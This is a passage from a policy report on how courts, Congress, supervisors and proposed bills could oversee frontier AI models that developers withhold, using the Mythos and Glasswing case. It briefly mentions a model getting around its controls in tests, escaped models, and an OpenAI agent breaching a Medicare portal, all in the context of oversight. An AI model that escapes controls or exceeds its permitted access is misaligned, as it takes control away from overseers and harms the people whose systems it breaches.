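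The day after the plaintiffs filed, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, and those in this case will probably ask the judge to dismiss it. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the disputed practice, which is hard when the main harm is in the future. Non-profits can sometimes meet this test by showing that they diverted staff and money to deal with the problem. The judge would also have to accept that a law about business practices can be used to stop a whole field of research, which seems unlikely.

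A lawsuit that eventually fails can still produce documents if it lasts long enough. Unlike in federal securities cases, where a request to dismiss usually halts discovery automatically, in California's state courts discovery continues unless the judge orders a pause. The companies would seek an order keeping trade secrets and security details confidential, so the plaintiffs' lawyers might learn a great deal they could not publish. The public would mostly see what the parties later used in open court, perhaps years after the models had become obsolete.

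### Legislators: letters now, subpoenas later

Any member of Congress can write to a developer, and the developer can ignore the letter. Anthropic loosened Glasswing's confidentiality terms after Gottheimer wrote about them, which suggests that letters can still work. But he had asked about one contract term, which the company could easily change. A developer would find it much harder to grant a request for the evidence on a model that its staff can't control.

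Other letters went to the administration, including one with the 12 questions to Lutnick about the June restrictions. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats pressed the White House in October about its unpublished framework for testing models. Companies may have given officials information about withheld models in confidence, so such letters can be an indirect way to reach it.

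Leading Democrats responded within a day to the Axios report on unreleased models by calling for new restrictions on AI, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Their party retakes Congress in January, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026), and will then control the committees that issue subpoenas.

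A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a company from obeying one, and knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime. Anthropic faced no consequences when it declined the European Parliament's invitation in May. If it refused a subpoena, Congress could hold it in contempt or go to court, though enforcement can take months or years and companies often negotiate over what they provide.

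A committee could also put the same questions to every large American developer at once:

1. Which models do your staff use that the public can't?
2. When did you start using each one, and for what work?
3. In how many tests did a model get around its controls?
4. Did any employee object to using or releasing it, and what did you do?

The answers would allow comparisons that a single whistleblower or securities filing could not, and would show whether the concerns in the Axios report are typical of the industry. Answers to the first two questions would be of little help to an attacker. For the third, a committee could publish the totals and keep the methods confidential. Committees can publish what they obtain, and the Constitution protects members from being sued for it, so companies have reason to fear that valuable research secrets will leak. A committee without technical staff may also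 not know which passages are safe to publish.

### What public pressure adds

Critics without legal power can also press a company directly. On 18 November, around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut, a public statement called it "not a safe AI company". The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised the company for racing to build such AI.

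Twelve days later, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that it did not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He admitted to many mistakes but thought the company's record supported the strategy overall. He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

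The statement may have encouraged Amodei to publish these details, but it probably did not cause the training delay, which an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned to Axios on 24 November. In October, Mowshowitz read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, so the delay suggests that either the company changed its mind or the filing understated what it was willing to do. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week figure without seeing the original schedule. The people who signed the statement can only ask for it, but an embedded evaluator or a committee with a subpoena might be able to see it.

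## Proposals to move the access decision outside the company

A congressional subpoena can reveal why a company withheld a model, but the company still decides who may use it. Several proposals from 2026 would give outsiders a say in that decision. Most would let them stop a developer from releasing or using a dangerous model. None provides a way to make a developer share a model with an organization it has turned down, such as a hospital network, although critics of Project Glasswing objected mainly to the choice of partners.

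### A named person, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues want one named person to own each consequential decision, such as the release of a model. The company would write a record before acting and add the outcome later. It would cover:

- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision, and what they said
- who decided
- whether the company could still stop or undo it
- what happened afterwards

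The public would read only a summary showing the owner's name, whether anyone had challenged the decision, and the outcome. The evidence and the challengers' names would go to a supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it.

The supervisor would be an independent team inside the company with the same access as an employee, much like METR's team at Anthropic. Unlike METR's team, it could halt certain actions listed in a contract, such as starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. All participating companies would pay into a common fund for these teams, so that none paid its own supervisor directly.

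Each company would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. If building takes four months and checking takes six, the company may be training the next model before anyone has finished reviewing the last one. The comparison is only a warning sign, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. Companies would also announce in advance which checks they must complete before the next step.

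A company could publish its records and clocks right away without anyone else's agreement. The power to stop a model requires the contract, which Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring into effect only once a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. They accept that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw, and that a lasting system needs a law. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in the idea.

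### An independent body for security projects

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might take over projects like Glasswing in the medium term. It did not say whether this body would choose who got a model or only coordinate software repairs. A body that chose partners could hear complaints from rejected applicants, which nobody outside Anthropic could do in April. But the developer could still decline to supply the model unless a contract or law required it to. In October, Anthropic set up its own application process and kept the decisions for itself.

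### Two bills with opposite burdens

The main AI bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had led her to support the draft. LegiScan lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

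The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest AI developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including models that only the company uses. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a loose standard. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy of each report. Officials who thought the redactions went too far could ask the department to review them.

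The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds as California's SB 53. The process would go like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
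2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.
4. The developer can then challenge the final order in court, where a judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

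On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But under this draft the government would have to win in court before it could block anything. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington would decide.

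*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains how hard it would be for the government to block a model under the draft bill. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

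Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53. Anthropic's bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but Hashim considers its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

The draft was also weaker than what Anthropic (2026) had proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. The framework suggested exploring licences for evaluators, rating them, and assigning well-rated ones to developers at random, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. It listed court enforcement as only one of several options. It also said Congress should override state laws only with a rigorous federal system.

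Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft and that Anthropic said it would revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough". He said the draft put the framework's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as what a company is asking for.

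Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. In June it had taken two products offline because of a letter that, by Anthropic's account, came with only verbal evidence. The FRONTIER Act would partly address that concern by requiring the secretary to state a basis for each order and send it to Congress within three days. The bill would also be federal officials' only means of restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter reportedly concerned foreign military use, so a future secretary might argue that a similar letter fell outside the bill.

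### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

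A developer that signed can still decide that outside testing is not appropriate for a withheld model. The shared alerts could be more useful, since Australia's government did not learn for months that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal. But the promise to share alerts has no deadline, so a developer could send one late and still keep it.

| Proposal | Who sees the model | Who sets criteria for access | Who can overrule the developer, and on what proof | How fast | What the public gets |
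|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A supervisor inside the company | The company | The supervisor, for actions listed in a contract that also sets the proof | Within time limits in the contract | The decision's owner, a summary of the record, two clocks |
| Anthropic's independent body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Medium term" | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier | The company, unless an order restricts who may use the model | The commerce secretary, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | At once | Redacted verifier reports and final orders |
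| Anthropic's draft bill | An evaluator that certifies itself | The company | A federal judge, if the government proves imminent catastrophic risk | When the judge rules | The court case, except for sealed parts |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | The company | Nobody | No deadline | No set publication |

### The Mythos decision with a published record

Suppose Anthropic had kept decision records in early 2026, when it was preparing to share Mythos Preview with its first partners.

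1. An executive takes responsibility for the plan to withhold the model from the public and lend it to about 50 organisations.
2. Staff list the evidence, including which checkpoint the British testers had and which one the partners will get.
3. An employee whose pay does not depend on the launch argues against the plan. She might object that the list has too few hospitals and water companies, or that the confidentiality terms would stop one hospital from warning another.
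4. The executive answers her in writing, and either changes the plan or goes ahead.
5. On 7 April, the public learns the executive's name and that somebody challenged the plan. The company adds the outcome later, including the unauthorised users who got in on the first day.

The main difference would have been timing. Schneier and Lie pointed out gaps in the list ten days after the launch, and Anthropic loosened the confidentiality terms after about five weeks. A competent challenger could have raised both problems before the launch, when they were easier to fix. The record would also have identified the checkpoints, but only to the supervisor, so the public could still have misread the British results until May.

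The executive could have overruled the employee on every point. A rejected hospital would have known whose decision it was but had no right to a reply. If the contract counted lending a model as a release, the supervisor could have delayed the launch, but it could not have added the hospital to the list.

### The Mythos decision in court

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the same decision would have gone differently.

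1. The Commerce Department looks for something to block. Anthropic is already keeping the model from the public, which leaves the partners' access and the staff's own use.
2. The department has to show that one of these presents a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack can do well over $1 billion in damage. The White House put the damage from the NotPetya attack of 2017 at about $10 billion. The British tests would help to show ability.
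3. The department then has to show that the danger is imminent, although the partners are banks and software companies searching for flaws in their own code.
4. Anthropic replies that blocking the partners would leave those flaws unrepaired, and the judge has to take that harm into account.
5. The judge most likely refuses the order, and Anthropic's list stands.

The department would probably never have filed the case, and events in April would have been the same. The draft protects the public against a reckless release, but Anthropic's critics objected to a cautious release to a narrow group. The FRONTIER Act would not have helped the organisations left out either, because it lets the secretary limit a model to particular users but not order a developer to give a user access.

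It could even have left the public knowing less. The bill lets a developer postpone its public report on a model that it lends out under confidentiality terms for security reasons, as long as the department gets the report. SB 53, which the bill would override, probably requires publication in that situation. The June framework from Anthropic has a similar gap, because it requires a system card only when a developer offers a model for general access. (Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview anyway.)

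The two bills would have mattered far more if Anthropic had decided to sell the model to everyone on 7 April. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could have suspended sales the same day. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had a much better case than it would have had against giving the partners access, but attackers could have used the model until a judge acted.

### Objections and replies

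Outside bodies lack expertise. The EU AI Office has a small safety team, and few specialists in frontier models work for governments. The FRONTIER Act would address this by licensing private verifiers, who could hire specialists for parts of an assessment. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law because it lets methods change. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. These are good arguments when the task is to assess a model, but choosing partners requires other knowledge, such as which water companies run outdated software and have staff who could repair it. AI developers have no special advantage there.

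Delay leaves software undefended, which is a serious objection to any committee that must approve each partner before work begins. The objection does not apply to a decision record, which a company could write while it negotiates with partners. A review could also take place after the first partners had started. Even a two-week wait would have taken up only about 4 to 8 per cent of the six to twelve months that Anthropic thought other developers needed to catch up, though hearing appeals from hundreds of applicants would take longer.

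Regulators can be captured by the companies they supervise. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator let Boeing check much of the aircraft itself, and 346 people later died in two crashes. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose its own verifier, so verifiers could win repeat business by being lenient. Licensing rules on conflicts of interest would help, but assigning verifiers at random, as Anthropic earlier suggested, would address the problem more directly.

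Politicians can capture a regulator too. The FRONTIER Act gives the final say to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, unlike a federal judge, who has life tenure. Under a compromise in Anthropic's June framework, an urgent restriction could start at once but would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This seems better than either bill because it would stop a dangerous release quickly and still make the government prove its case.

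**A national body cannot represent other countries.** Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called American control of these models volatile and warned that it undercuts global safety. Neither bill would give a Belgian power company a say in Washington. National supervisors enforce banking rules, but authorities from 28 jurisdictions agree on common standards through the Basel Committee. A similar arrangement for AI would need the participation of the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, and the Paris Call does not have it. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors and customers will demand the same answers from developers everywhere. That might work on a company that needs their money, but less well when customers are competing for access to a scarce model.

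A decision record has little practical effect unless it carries consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree, and would therefore require a public review after a serious failure. The review would judge whether the owner had answered the warnings as well as whether things turned out badly. Even before a contract or law requires such a review, existing bodies could use a published record. California's attorney general could compare it with the company's other statements about catastrophic risk, and a congressional committee could call the person named in it to testify.

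### Antitrust and common access rules

Developers could agree among themselves on who gets access. A common rule would stop a security firm refused by one company from getting an equally capable model from another. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement about whom to refuse would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

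If three developers agreed to give their best cyber models only to firms with a certain accreditation, a start-up without it would lose access to all three, while established security companies would keep theirs. The start-up could sue the developers for organising a boycott. The developers could answer that the rule keeps attackers out, but a safety motive is not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

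Developers already face a lawsuit even without a written agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

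Both may be right about different kinds of work. Companies can usually share test methods or warn each other about an attack with little legal risk, because they still compete for customers. Agreeing on who may buy a model, or when to release it, is much riskier.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The two federal antitrust agencies gave such guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, saying that properly designed sharing of information about threats was unlikely to cause problems. Guidance can come quickly, and it doesn't give the largest developers legal protection they could use to keep out smaller rivals. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so the chatbot subscribers could have sued anyway. An exemption written into law could stop such suits, but it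 would need tight limits to keep the companies from also discussing prices or dividing up customers.

A law that set the access rules would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that each obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a law. The developers could therefore ask Congress for common criteria and an outside appeal for rejected applicants, even if they could not safely agree on criteria among themselves.
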